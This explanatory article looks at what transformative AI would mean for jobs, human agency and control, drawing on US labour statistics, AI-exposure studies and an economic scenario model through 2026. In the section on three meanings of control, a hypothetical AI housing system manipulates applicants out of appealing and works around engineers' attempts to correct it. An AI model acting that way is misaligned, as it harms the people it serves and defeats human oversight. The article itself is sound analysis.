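# Understanding what transformative AI would mean: jobs, human agency and control of the future

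## What is transformative AI, and why is it so often discussed as a question about jobs?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. In November 2026 a mathematician working with an AI system proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. US unemployment that month was 4.0 percent, as Rainey reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026), which is low by the standards of the past fifty years. Most people hear about AI's effects through employment figures like this one. These figures are worth following, but a society could change a great deal in how it does science or who governs it before they moved.

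### What the term means

The term took hold through Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, which wanted a name for the largest effects AI might have. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave a rough definition and a detailed one. The rough definition compares AI's effect with the agricultural and industrial revolutions and allows for something larger. Under the detailed definition, AI is transformative if it meets any one of these conditions:

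- AI systems could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives a transition on that scale.
- AI systems could perform the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of its wages, unaided and for roughly what it costs to employ people.
- A technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, drives the transition directly.

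Only the condition about tasks and wages mentions jobs, and it concerns what AI could do at a competitive price, not whether anyone has lost work. If firms adopted the systems slowly, or laws required human staff, AI could meet the condition while unemployment stayed low. The surveillance case has even less to do with the labour market. A government that needs only a handful of analysts to read everyone's messages has changed its country's politics, even if it dismissed nobody.

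AI Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* distinguishes transformative AI, which is defined by its effect on the world, from two related terms that describe what a system can do. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task, which is close to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky expected that either would very likely count as transformative. A narrower system might also qualify if it was superb at designing experiments and sped up science enough, even if it was poor at most other things.

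Defining the term by its effects means that nobody can tell from a system's test scores whether it is transformative, and Karnofsky conceded that both definitions leave a good deal to individual judgement. People also use "transformative" for any technology that matters commercially. Open Philanthropy later published a short note to stress that it meant something far bigger than people usually mean by a "4th industrial revolution".

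The AI of late 2026 has come a long way toward meeting the condition about science. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes six months of results. In May, a model from OpenAI settled a fairly well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries one of the Millennium Prizes, and in October it released 706 significant results at once. Then Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model, Claude. Terence Tao, one of the most distinguished living mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

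It is uncertain whether such ability carries over to less abstract work, and Williams conceded that it may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. The proof also does not meet Karnofsky's condition, because a human mathematician took part and it has not yet led to any new technology. But it is direct evidence about AI's capacity for research, and it had no visible effect on the payroll figures.

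### Why employment became the usual measure

Transformative AI is often discussed as a question about jobs partly because unemployment is regularly measured. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a monthly unemployment rate, the share of people working or looking for work who don't have a job, with data going back decades. There is no comparable measure of, for example, how much a parliament can still decide.

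Jobs are also familiar. Most adults have had one, many have feared losing one, and most households depend on wages. Governments already have unemployment insurance, retraining schemes and public works, and in the United States the Employment Act of 1946 made employment a federal responsibility. Officials therefore know which department should respond if AI threatens jobs, but it is much less clear who should respond if a society is losing its ability to change course.

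The habit of discussing AI in terms of jobs is also old within the field. In 1965, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, expected that machines would be able to take over any human function in an organisation. According to *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he discussed the consequences in purely economic terms.

Another advantage of predictions about employment is that anyone can check them later. People have been predicting how computers would affect employment for more than seventy years.

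### Earlier alarms about automation

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, was among the first. In 1949 he wrote to Walter Reuther, the president of the car workers' union, to warn him how automatic factories would affect its members. A year later, in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he predicted unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s seem "a pleasant joke". At the worst point of that depression, about a quarter of American workers were unemployed. The rate did drift upwards in the decade after Wiener's book, from around 3 percent at the end of the Korean War, but it came nowhere near that level.

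The drift was enough to keep people worried. In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and what it called cybernation, the combination of computers with self-regulating machines.

The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution argued that cybernation was breaking the link between jobs and income. It reasoned that most people get their income, and so their power to buy things, from a job, while machines can produce more and more with fewer workers. The displaced workers can no longer buy what the machines could make, so firms leave those goods unmade, and other workers lose their jobs in turn. The committee concluded that the state should guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right. It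 also distrusted the official unemployment rate, then about 5.5 percent, because the rate leaves out people who have given up looking for work. It estimated that more than 8 million Americans wanted work and had none, twice the official count.

Events contradicted the forecast almost at once. Unemployment fell to about 5.0 percent by August 1964 and to 3.8 percent by February 1966 (Conversable Economist, 2014). Private employers kept hiring, although the committee had expected them to create no significant number of new jobs. Congress never enacted a general right to an income. The complaint about the unemployment rate was sound, however, and the rate still omits people who have stopped looking for work.

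Congress had meanwhile set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress to study the matter, during what the historian McGee, in *Confronting Automation*, calls an "automation panic". A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought the commission's purpose was to exorcise the fear of technological unemployment. Its fourteen members included the economist Robert Solow, the head of IBM and Walter Reuther, to whom Wiener had written. The commission published its findings in February 1966 as *Technology and the American Economy*.

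The commissioners wrote that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". They thought the public debate had confused the question of which workers lose their jobs with the question of how many people are out of work overall. They held that technology does much to decide who loses a job, while total unemployment depends on how fast output grows. Output per hour and the number of people wanting work both rise each year, and unemployment falls only if total output grows faster than those two rates combined, less any fall in average working hours. Between 1953 and 1960 output grew by 2.4 percent a year, less than half its earlier pace, and unemployment rose. After 1960 output grew by more than 4.5 percent a year, helped later by tax cuts, and unemployment fell from 5.6 to 4.1 percent. Machines were improving throughout, so the commissioners blamed weak demand for the earlier rise.

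They still favored government action, recommending a floor under family incomes and public jobs for people whom no one else would hire. The events of the following decade supported their view on the central question. Unemployment reached 9 percent in 1975, but this was during a recession that followed an oil shock, and productivity growth had already slowed. A 1987 National Academies study similarly concluded that the country needed rapid technological change to keep jobs and wages growing.

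The best-known recent estimate is from *The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, which found that 47 percent of US employment was in occupations at high risk of automation. Frey and Osborne had machine-learning researchers judge whether a computer could do each of 70 occupations, then trained a statistical model on those judgements to score 702 occupations. They wrote that the high-risk jobs could in principle be automated, perhaps within a decade or two, but declined to estimate how many actually would be. News reports often presented the figure as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn looked at the separate tasks within each job, many of which are hard to automate even in a high-risk occupation, and arrived at 9 percent. Thirteen years after the original estimate,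 the United States has many more jobs.

This record is a good reason to distrust any confident date for mass unemployment, but it is weaker evidence that mass unemployment can never come. The commissioners considered only the next ten years, and their reasoning depends on employers needing people to meet growing demand. That was true of every machine they studied, but it would not be true of AI that met Karnofsky's condition about jobs, because employers could meet much of the new demand with more AI at a similar price. The Triple Revolution group may have been wrong about the computers of 1964 but right about what would follow if machines became general substitutes for workers.

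### Three meanings of control

Both groups in the 1960s were arguing about who should steer the country's future, as well as about employment. The Triple Revolution memorandum has a passage on "gaining control of our future", and its signatories wanted elected bodies to plan how automation spread. The automation commission split over much the same question, which no unemployment figure could have settled. Most members liked the idea of a permanent national body of private citizens to discuss the country's goals. Reuther and four others wanted to go further and adopt democratic economic planning. Philip Sporn, from the electricity industry, replied that handing such questions to a select few would be "the denial of the essence of a free society".

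In discussions of AI the word "control" has at least three meanings, and arguments often slide between them.

**A person's control of their own life** is part of what philosophers and social scientists call human agency, the capacity of people, alone or together, to form their own aims and affect what happens. Someone can lose part of it without losing a salary. Alpöge, whose career is presumably safe, described the end of the Riemann problem as "a loss of a principal guiding light", but was also hopeful about what AI would do for science. Harrison Dupré quoted the statement in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026).

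Collective control is a society's ability to choose its direction and to reverse that choice later. The ability to reverse a choice matters as much as the ability to make it, since a country that votes for an arrangement it can never undo gives up its control by doing so. Writers on gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state, mostly have this kind of control in mind.

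**Humanity's control of AI systems.** This is the question of whether people can direct, correct and switch off the systems they build. In Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and it converts the solar system into computing hardware to do so. Claude has since helped find the proof without doing anything like that. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, explains that they ran several independent checkers on an inert copy, so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Nobody had to trust the system that produced the proof, but few other kinds of work can be checked that strictly.

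People can have one of these without another. A government might use perfectly obedient AI systems to abolish elections. People would still control AI, but the society would have lost control of its direction. A person may also live freely and comfortably in a country that can no longer change direction.

People can also lose all three while keeping their jobs. For example, a housing officer in a mid-sized town decides which families move up the waiting list. The council buys an AI system, and the officer keeps the post and the pay, and still counts as employed in the monthly survey. Soon the system ranks the applicants and the officer just signs. Overruling it means writing a justification and getting a worse appraisal, so the officer stops doing it, and has lost much of the say over their own working life. The councillors used to argue every spring about whether young families or the elderly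 should come first. Now none of them can work out what rule the system follows, and no one remembers how to run the list without it, so the town has lost control of its housing policy even though it still holds elections. If the system then starts talking applicants out of appealing so that it can close files faster, which nobody asked it to do, and finds ways around the engineers' attempts to correct it, people have lost control of the AI as well.

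## What do employment statistics show about AI, and what do they miss?

A housing officer who signs whatever an AI system recommends would still count as employed, because the interviewers who collect employment figures ask whether people worked but not how much they got to decide. For the same reason, the figures miss much of what AI might do to a job short of ending it. Even when jobs disappear, the unemployment rate can stay low, and when it rises, it is hard to tell whether AI was the cause.

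### How the unemployment rate works

Every month the US Census Bureau surveys about 60,000 households for the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Interviewers ask what each person aged 16 or over was doing in one particular week, normally the one that includes the 12th. As the Bureau of Labor Statistics explains in *The Employment Situation* (2026), its monthly release, the answers place everyone in one of three groups:

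- Employed people did any paid work at all that week, worked in their own business, or put in at least 15 unpaid hours in a family firm. People who were away from their job through illness or on holiday also count.
- Unemployed people had no work, were available for it, and had made a specific effort to find some in the previous four weeks. Workers on temporary layoff who expect their employer to call them back count even if they haven't looked.
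- Everyone else is outside the labour force. Most of these people are retired, studying, ill or caring for someone, but the group also includes people who want a job and have not looked for one lately.

In October 2026, 7.1 million of the 170.7 million people in the first two groups were unemployed, a rate of 4.1 percent. People can count as unemployed whether or not they receive unemployment benefits. A graduate who works four hours a week in a café counts as employed, and so do the 4.8 million Americans who worked part time that month because they couldn't get full-time hours.

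Another 6.0 million people outside the labour force said they wanted a job. Counting all of them as unemployed would have put October's rate at about 7.4 percent. That definition would be too broad for most purposes, since many of them had not looked for work in over a year or could not have started a job. Only 448,000 were "discouraged workers", the bureau's term for people who had stopped looking because they believed there were no jobs for them.

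Under these definitions, jobs can disappear while the unemployment rate barely changes. For example, a town might have 100 adults, of whom 57 work, 3 are looking for work and 40 do neither. Over the next year, five office workers retire, and their employers use AI to do the work instead of filling the posts. Five students who would have applied for those posts finish their courses, search for a few months, find nothing and stop looking.

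| | Before | After, if the five graduates give up | After, if they keep looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 57 | 52 | 52 |
| Looking for work | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Neither | 40 | 45 | 40 |
| Unemployment rate | 5.0% | 5.5% | 13.3% |
| Adults with a job | 57% | 52% | 52% |

The town has lost almost 9 percent of its jobs without any employer dismissing anyone, and the unemployment rate has risen by less than half a point. If one of the three original jobseekers also stopped looking for work, the rate would be 2 out of 54, or 3.7 percent, which is lower than before the jobs were lost.

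The share of adults with a job, which the bureau publishes every month, would show the loss. But that share also falls when a population ages, so economists often look only at people between 25 and 54, few of whom have retired. This age range leaves out most people who are just starting work, the group in which researchers have found the strongest signs of an AI effect.

### The November 2026 jobs report

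US employers cut 6,000 jobs from their payrolls in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000. Yet unemployment was 4.0 percent, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier, and the number of unemployed people had fallen from 7.8 million to 6.9 million, as Carbonaro reported in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (2026). Carbonaro quoted one economist who called the jobs report "a shocker", while Rainey quoted another who called it "awesomely strong".

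Part of the explanation is that the two numbers come from different surveys. The payroll figure comes from about 119,000 businesses and government agencies, which report how many people they paid. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, payroll employment has to change by about 122,000 in a month before the change is statistically significant, so nobody can distinguish a loss of 6,000 from a modest gain. The household survey is even noisier, and the threshold for its employment figure is about 650,000.

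The United States also needs far fewer new jobs than it did to keep its unemployment rate steady. Economists call the number needed each month break-even employment growth, and it is high when many young people and immigrants are joining the labour force. It fell from as much as 243,000 a month in early 2025 to 25,000 a month in 2026, according to figures Gooding cited in *How Historic US Population Decline, Fueled by Trump, Could Impact Americans* (2026).

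Lower immigration accounts for most of the drop. Arrivals fell from about 4.7 million in 2024 to 2.6 million in 2025. *Macroeconomic Implications of Immigration Flows, 2025–2028* (Veuger, Edelberg and Watson, American Enterprise Institute, 2026) projects that between 340,000 and 890,000 more people will leave the country in 2026 than enter it. Births will exceed deaths by only about 500,000, so at the midpoint of that range the population would shrink by roughly 115,000, as Brown calculated in *U.S. population could shrink this year for the first time* (2026). Ageing adds to the drop. When someone retires, the labour force loses a worker, and either an unemployed person fills the vacancy or, as in the town of 100, the job ends.

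The labour force grew by 337,000 between November 2025 and November 2026, according to an experimental series that corrects for changes in the population estimates. That is a sharp slowdown from the year before, when it grew by more than a million. Rainey and others reported that the labour force had shrunk by a million over the year, but Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, showed that this figure is an artefact. The Bureau of Labor Statistics adopts new population estimates each January without revising the earlier months, so its figures for the two Novembers are based on different estimates.

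Slow growth in the labour force can hide the effects of AI on jobs. If AI had led employers to create 50,000 fewer jobs a month in 2024, unemployment would have risen. In 2026 the same loss could raise unemployment much less, because the labour force is barely growing. Employers who are short of staff usually have to pay more, but hourly pay rose by only 3.0 percent over the year, the slowest pace since May 2021 and less than inflation. This is a small hint that demand for workers has weakened too, which could have many causes besides AI. AI is also adding jobs in some places, and national totals combine these gains with any losses elsewhere. Rainey, for example, credited investment in AI with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November.

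### How researchers score an occupation's exposure to AI

*Will we know when AI is taking our jobs?* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) points out that monthly jobs data show changes in employment but not their causes. If the technology sector loses 57,000 jobs in a year, some may have been lost to AI and others to high interest rates. To separate AI from other causes, researchers usually rank occupations by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is already used for. They then check whether employment has changed differently in the most exposed occupations.

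Most AI exposure scores start with O*NET, a US database that lists the tasks involved in some 800 occupations. In the 2023 paper *GPTs are GPTs*, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues gave each task a score of 1 if a language model alone could halve the time it takes, 0.5 if that would require software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. They concluded that about 80 percent of American workers had jobs in which at least a tenth of the tasks were exposed, and that 19 percent had jobs in which at least half were.

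Suppose a receptionist spends 40 percent of the week answering callers' questions, 30 percent booking appointments, 20 percent greeting visitors and 10 percent typing letters. A rater might give the letters a 1, the bookings and calls a 0.5, and the greeting a 0. Weighting these scores by time gives the receptionist an exposure of 45 percent. Another rater, who thinks a model can already handle calls with no extra software, would give the calls a 1, raising the exposure to 65 percent. A third, who thinks callers want a human being, might give the calls a 0, lowering it to 25 percent.

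Brookings, a Washington think tank, noted in a review of this research that the raters are sometimes people and sometimes language models. Two raters of either kind can disagree because they have to guess about software that might not exist yet, and because the scale doesn't specify how good the result has to be. Models also haven't observed the jobs they rate, and they differ in what they learned about AI's abilities during training, so an older model will probably underrate newer systems. These disagreements matter because a study's result can depend on which occupations it places in the top group.

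Other researchers measure what people already use AI for. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), a study from Anthropic, scored occupations by how much of their work AI covers. It counted a task as covered if a language model could in theory speed it up and people used Claude for it often enough at work. Tasks that users had fully automated got full weight, and tasks where Claude only assisted a person got half. Computer programmers scored highest, with 75 percent of their work covered, followed by customer service representatives. About 30 percent of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, had no coverage.

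Scores for potential exposure and recorded use can differ widely. Language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of the tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, but Claude covered 33 percent. Many clerical occupations also have high potential exposure and low recorded use. Usage scores also depend on who a company's customers are. Programmers are especially fond of Claude, while a clerk who uses a rival product doesn't appear in Anthropic's data.

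These scores are better than guesswork, though. Chandar (2025), in *AI and Labor Markets*, pointed out that the ratings of Eloundou and colleagues correlate very closely with how people later used Microsoft's Copilot, and that several studies suggest they predict changes in employment, which random scores would not. They are a rough guide to where to look for effects on jobs, but a high score does not mean that a job is about to disappear. A worker who finishes half the tasks in half the time may do more of the rest.

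### What the studies have found

The broadest study is by researchers at Yale University's Budget Lab, who summarised it in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*. They tracked the mix of occupations in the US workforce for 33 months after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the share of people in occupations highly exposed to AI should have fallen. It stayed steady, and unemployed people were no more likely than before to come from exposed occupations. The overall mix changed slightly faster than in the early years of computers and the internet, but the faster change began before ChatGPT launched. The researchers acknowledged that their method would miss small disruptions, though it would detect widespread ones.

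The best-known evidence of a small effect of AI on employment comes from a Stanford paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). It uses monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest provider of payroll software in the United States, to track workers in detail by age and occupation. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, was 16 percent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. This does not mean that 16 percent of young workers lost their jobs. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations was stable, and pay changed little.

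The paper tests other explanations for the decline in junior employment. A struggling firm might stop hiring juniors for reasons unrelated to AI, so the paper compares jobs exposed to AI with unexposed jobs in the same firm at the same time. The decline also remained after excluding technology companies, which had hired too many people during the pandemic, and jobs that people can do from home, which firms might have moved abroad. It was largely confined to occupations in which people use AI to automate tasks, with no similar decline where they use it mainly as an aid. This difference is the most persuasive part of the paper, because few other explanations would predict it.

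Using the government's household survey, Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, another think tank, reached a different conclusion in 2025. According to Brookings, they found that unemployment had risen less among workers in occupations highly exposed to AI than among other workers, and that this result broadly held across several exposure scores.

Massenkoff and McCrory also used the household survey, in March 2026, and their results partly support both sides. They compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30 percent who had no exposure, and found no significant difference in how unemployment had changed since 2022. Among workers aged 22 to 25, about 2 percent started a new job in an unexposed occupation each month, and this rate held steady, but the rate for highly exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point in 2024. Averaged over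 the period since ChatGPT's launch, the rate for exposed occupations was 14 percent below its 2022 level, a drop that is only just statistically significant. There was no such drop for workers over 25. The study comes from Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in how people see AI's effect on jobs, but the survey is public and anyone can check the result.

Two studies from September 2026 used more recent data. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined June, July and August 2026, when new graduates were looking for work and AI was in wider use than in any earlier summer. Unemployment among recent graduates had not jumped compared with previous summers, nor had it risen significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't looking added nearly two percentage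 points to the graduates' unemployment rate, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

The Census Bureau working paper *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) found that, among graduates with the degrees most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

### Why the results differ

Some of these findings are compatible, because the researchers measured different things. Fairlie and Wu looked mainly at unemployment, and the Census paper at employment and pay. The household survey counts a computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop as employed, even though that graduate will earn less than last year's graduates did. The Census result also covers only the most exposed degrees, and a loss among those graduates could be hard to see in an average for all graduates. These differences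 don't fully reconcile the findings, though, because if many of the graduates without jobs wanted work, the wider definition of unemployment should have counted at least some of them.

The household survey identifies an unemployed person's occupation from their last job, so someone who has never had a job has no occupation and no exposure score. If AI mainly stops firms from hiring beginners, comparisons of unemployment between exposed and unexposed occupations miss the people it affects most. This is why Massenkoff and McCrory turned to hiring data, and it may explain much of the gap between the payroll study's findings and those of Eckhardt and Goldschlag.

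Small samples make this worse. Sixty thousand households contain perhaps 120,000 adults, so each adult represents more than 2,000 people in the population. An occupation that employs 100,000 people in their early twenties would have about forty respondents, and a 16 percent fall would mean about seven fewer, which could easily happen by chance. ADP's records don't have this problem, but they cover only firms that buy ADP's software. Chandar thinks this limited coverage matters less than what caused the fall, since a real effect across tens of thousands of firms would be important even if other firms had escaped it.

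The main dispute about cause is over timing. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet found that job advertisements in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT was available. Interest rates were rising steeply then, and they think this fits the decline better than AI does. Brookings reported that Morgan Frank and colleagues found much the same. Chandar answers that expensive borrowing should affect hiring throughout a firm, so comparing jobs within the same firm removes its effect. This works only if a firm under financial pressure cuts all kinds of jobs about equally. If it postpones new software projects first, junior programmers will suffer more than junior electricians at the same company, and the result will look like an effect of AI. The payroll data alone can't rule this out, although it isn't obvious that higher interest rates would spare occupations in which AI mainly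 helps workers.

Evidence from other countries is just as mixed. Bouke Klein Teeselink found that British firms exposed to AI had cut entry-level hiring substantially. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no difference in entry-level hiring between firms that had adopted AI and firms that hadn't. Chandar, who helped write the payroll study, first thought AI was having almost no effect on employment. He now believes it may have contributed meaningfully to the slowdown in entry-level hiring, though its effect on total employment is probably still small. That seems a fair reading of the evidence to late 2025, and the autumn 2026 studies give little reason to change it much.

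### What the figures leave out

Employment statistics don't record the jobs that firms decide not to create. If a firm that would have hired ten trainees in 2027 hires only four, it has dismissed no one, and the six others it might have hired don't know they were affected. In aggregate, such decisions look like slow hiring, which has several other causes in 2026. The harm may also take a long time to appear. A law firm that stops training juniors because AI can draft its contracts might notice nothing for a decade, until it runs short of people with enough experience to check the drafts.

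Changes within a job are even harder to see. A translator who now corrects machine output instead of translating has the same job title, and so does a programmer who now mostly reviews code. This shift frees some people from drudgery but takes away the part of the job that others were good at. The Budget Lab's measure would not detect it, because it tracks how many people are in each occupation, not what they do at work. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Monroe, 2026) describes an attempt to fill this gap with a nationally representative survey of how workers are adopting AI in their jobs.

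Workers' pay and status can fall even when employment doesn't. A paralegal who is laid off and finds work as a warehouse supervisor within a month barely affects the unemployment rate, even if the new job pays a third less and uses none of their ten years of experience. Average wages should eventually reflect many such moves, but they also depend on inflation, migration and who is working. The unemployment rate also doesn't measure the share of national income that goes to workers.

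Employment statistics also lag behind changes in AI. The government publishes its monthly figures within weeks, but researchers need many months of them to separate a trend from noise, and then time to write up their findings. The Budget Lab's 33 months of data ended in the summer of 2025, and the payroll records behind the 16 percent figure ended that September. The AI system that settled Erdős's conjecture appeared eight months later. Much of the best evidence about AI and jobs therefore concerns systems well behind those now in use. Firms also take time to reorganise around any AI system. Brookings cites a Census Bureau survey in which fewer than a fifth of firms were using AI in any capacity. Earlier waves of technology took years or decades to appear in economic data.

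Even the share of firms using AI is uncertain. Chandar compared a Census estimate of about 10 percent with one of 44 percent from Ramp, a company that tracks business spending. The Census asked whether firms used AI to produce goods or services, so a retailer that used it only in the back office might have answered no. Only 16 percent of firms replied. Ramp counted paid subscriptions among its own customers, who are probably keener on new software than most firms. Chief executives' announcements are a poor substitute for these data, because an executive who has to cut staff would rather credit AI than admit to having hired too many people during the pandemic.

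### What stable figures rule out

Despite these faults, the statistics are good enough to show that AI has not already put masses of Americans out of work, as some people claim. Massenkoff and McCrory calculate that if every worker in the most exposed tenth of the workforce lost their job, unemployment in the most exposed quarter would rise from 3 to 43 percent, and the national rate from 4 to 13 percent. Their analysis should also detect a much smaller rise among exposed workers, from 3 to 6 percent, similar to the doubling of US unemployment in the recession of 2007 to 2009, but no such rise has happened.

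Large numbers of people also cannot have left the labour force unnoticed, as they did in the town of 100. Losing five jobs per hundred adults would mean losing nearly 14 million jobs in the United States, which would have clearly lowered the share of adults with a job. That share was 59.3 percent in October 2026 and had hardly changed since January. Among people of prime working age it was 80.7 percent in November, unchanged from the month before, according to Berger, who thinks the job market has been slowly improving all year.

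The figures don't rule out a smaller effect. Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that they could detect a difference of about one percentage point in unemployment between exposed and unexposed workers. The most exposed quarter of the workforce is roughly 40 million people, so AI could have put a few hundred thousand of them out of work without a clear change in the figures. That would be serious for those people, though far from mass unemployment. Stable figures are also weak evidence about the future, particularly when AI is improving faster than researchers can collect data on it.

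Better data could fix several of these problems. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) gives researchers an official classification to compare with the private ones. Brynjolfsson and Nela Richardson of ADP are working on a live dashboard to track entry-level work, as Lichtenberg reported in *'It's not going away'* (2026). This would shorten the delay. The Budget Lab's researchers want all the leading AI companies to publish data on how people and businesses use their products, as Anthropic already does in part. They are especially interested in businesses that connect to a model directly through software, because 77 percent of such use of Claude automated tasks, while about half of ordinary chatbot use assisted someone.

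Finding out whether AI is the cause would take an experiment. Chandar suggests that an AI company could offer discounts to randomly chosen firms and follow their hiring for months or years. Because the choice would be random, interest rates and pandemic overhiring would affect firms with and without the discount equally, and any lasting difference in how many young people they hired would be due to AI.

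## What do economic models add to the unemployment rate?

Economists build models to work out what AI might do by 2030, because even a well-designed experiment could only show what it had already done to hiring. These models are sets of equations that turn assumptions about AI into figures for the whole economy. The figures include unemployment, gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what a country produces in a year), the pay of different groups, and the labour share, which is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital. GDP, pay and the labour share can all change a great deal while unemployment barely moves.

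*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the US economy to 2030 under three sets of assumptions, called modest, substantial and extreme change. It attaches no probabilities to these scenarios and does not offer them as predictions. The paper comes from Anthropic, so it has the same conflict of interest as Massenkoff and McCrory's study, although many outside economists criticised a draft.

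### How the model works

The model divides the economy into tasks, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history. In the model, AI can affect only the tasks in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ about 62 percent of American workers. It has no direct effect on the work of cooks, builders or electricians. Users of the model must then make six main assumptions about 2030.

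| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on each task done with AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's tasks that it does without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Time a displaced worker needs to find a new kind of job | 3 months | 6 months | 13 months |

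The months in the last row are approximate. The model uses a more abstract measure of how hard it is to change occupation, converted here to months with the method Korinek and colleagues applied to their survey answers. For comparison, they estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 percent of the economy's work and that people used it for a tenth of that, or 1.4 percent of all work.

In the substantial scenario, by 2030 AI can affect 30 of every 100 hours of work in the 2024 economy, but people use it for only 12. AI does 9 of those 12 hours alone and helps a worker with the other 3. Firms also create one new task for every four they automate, which adds back a little over 2 hours, so people still do about 93 hours of work, compared with 73 in the extreme scenario.

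This doesn't mean that 7 or 27 percent of people lose their jobs, because cheaper office work raises demand for work that AI can't do. If architects and planning officials get through designs faster, for example, developers start more buildings and need more bricklayers. Some office workers therefore have to change occupation, which takes time because employers outside their field are less likely to hire them. Unemployment rises by the number of people who have lost jobs in cognitive occupations and not yet found work in other occupations.

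The productivity gain is roughly the product of four numbers. In the substantial scenario, these are 0.30 (the work AI can affect), 0.40 (how much people use it), 0.45 (the 57 percent gain, expressed as a logarithm) and 0.60 (labour's share of income). Their product is 0.032, meaning the economy gets about 3 percent more out of the same workers and equipment. GDP rises by more because AI also makes it profitable to invest in computers and other equipment, which leaves the stock of capital 14 percent larger.

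How much of the gain reaches workers depends on how easily the economy can add that capital. If investors could supply any amount of it at the usual return, the average wage in the substantial scenario would be 5.6 percent higher than without AI. When capital is scarce, its owners can charge more for it and less is left for wages. Under the intermediate assumption that the paper uses, the average wage rises by 2.1 percent, and if capital is very slow to expand, it falls by 1.6 percent. Nobody knows which of these assumptions is right for AI, so the average wage could rise or fall.

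### Large changes with ordinary unemployment

The three scenarios lead to these results at the start of 2030:

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Korinek and colleagues rank AI above the internet in the substantial scenario. The economy grows by 5.4 percent in a year, faster than at the height of the dot-com boom, and cognitive occupations lose almost 4 percent of their jobs. Yet unemployment is 4.6 percent, close to the actual US rate of 4.5 percent in November 2025. The actual rate then fell by half a point in a year, which is most of the difference between the modest and substantial scenarios. It would therefore be impossible to tell from the unemployment rate alone which of the two scenarios the country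 was in.

Unemployment stays low in the substantial scenario because most displaced workers find other work before 2030. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a public website based on the model, has a chart whose figures match this scenario. Of every 1,000 workers, 25 have to leave cognitive work. By 2030, 18 of them have moved to another kind of job and 7 have not. Only those 7 count toward the unemployment rate, though many of the 18 may have been through the worst year of their working lives.

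Unemployment of 11.9 percent, as in the extreme scenario, would exceed the peak after the 2008 financial crisis. But this result depends on the assumption that pay in cognitive occupations adjusts slowly, closing about half the gap to its market level each year. If pay adjusted at once, employers would keep most of the people who would otherwise lose their jobs, at much lower wages. Unemployment in the extreme scenario would then be 3.1 percent, the lowest since the 1950s, but cognitive workers would earn 42 percent less than they would have without AI. This version is unlikely because employers rarely cut pay that fast, but it shows that unemployment could be low even during an economic upheaval.

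### Who gets the income

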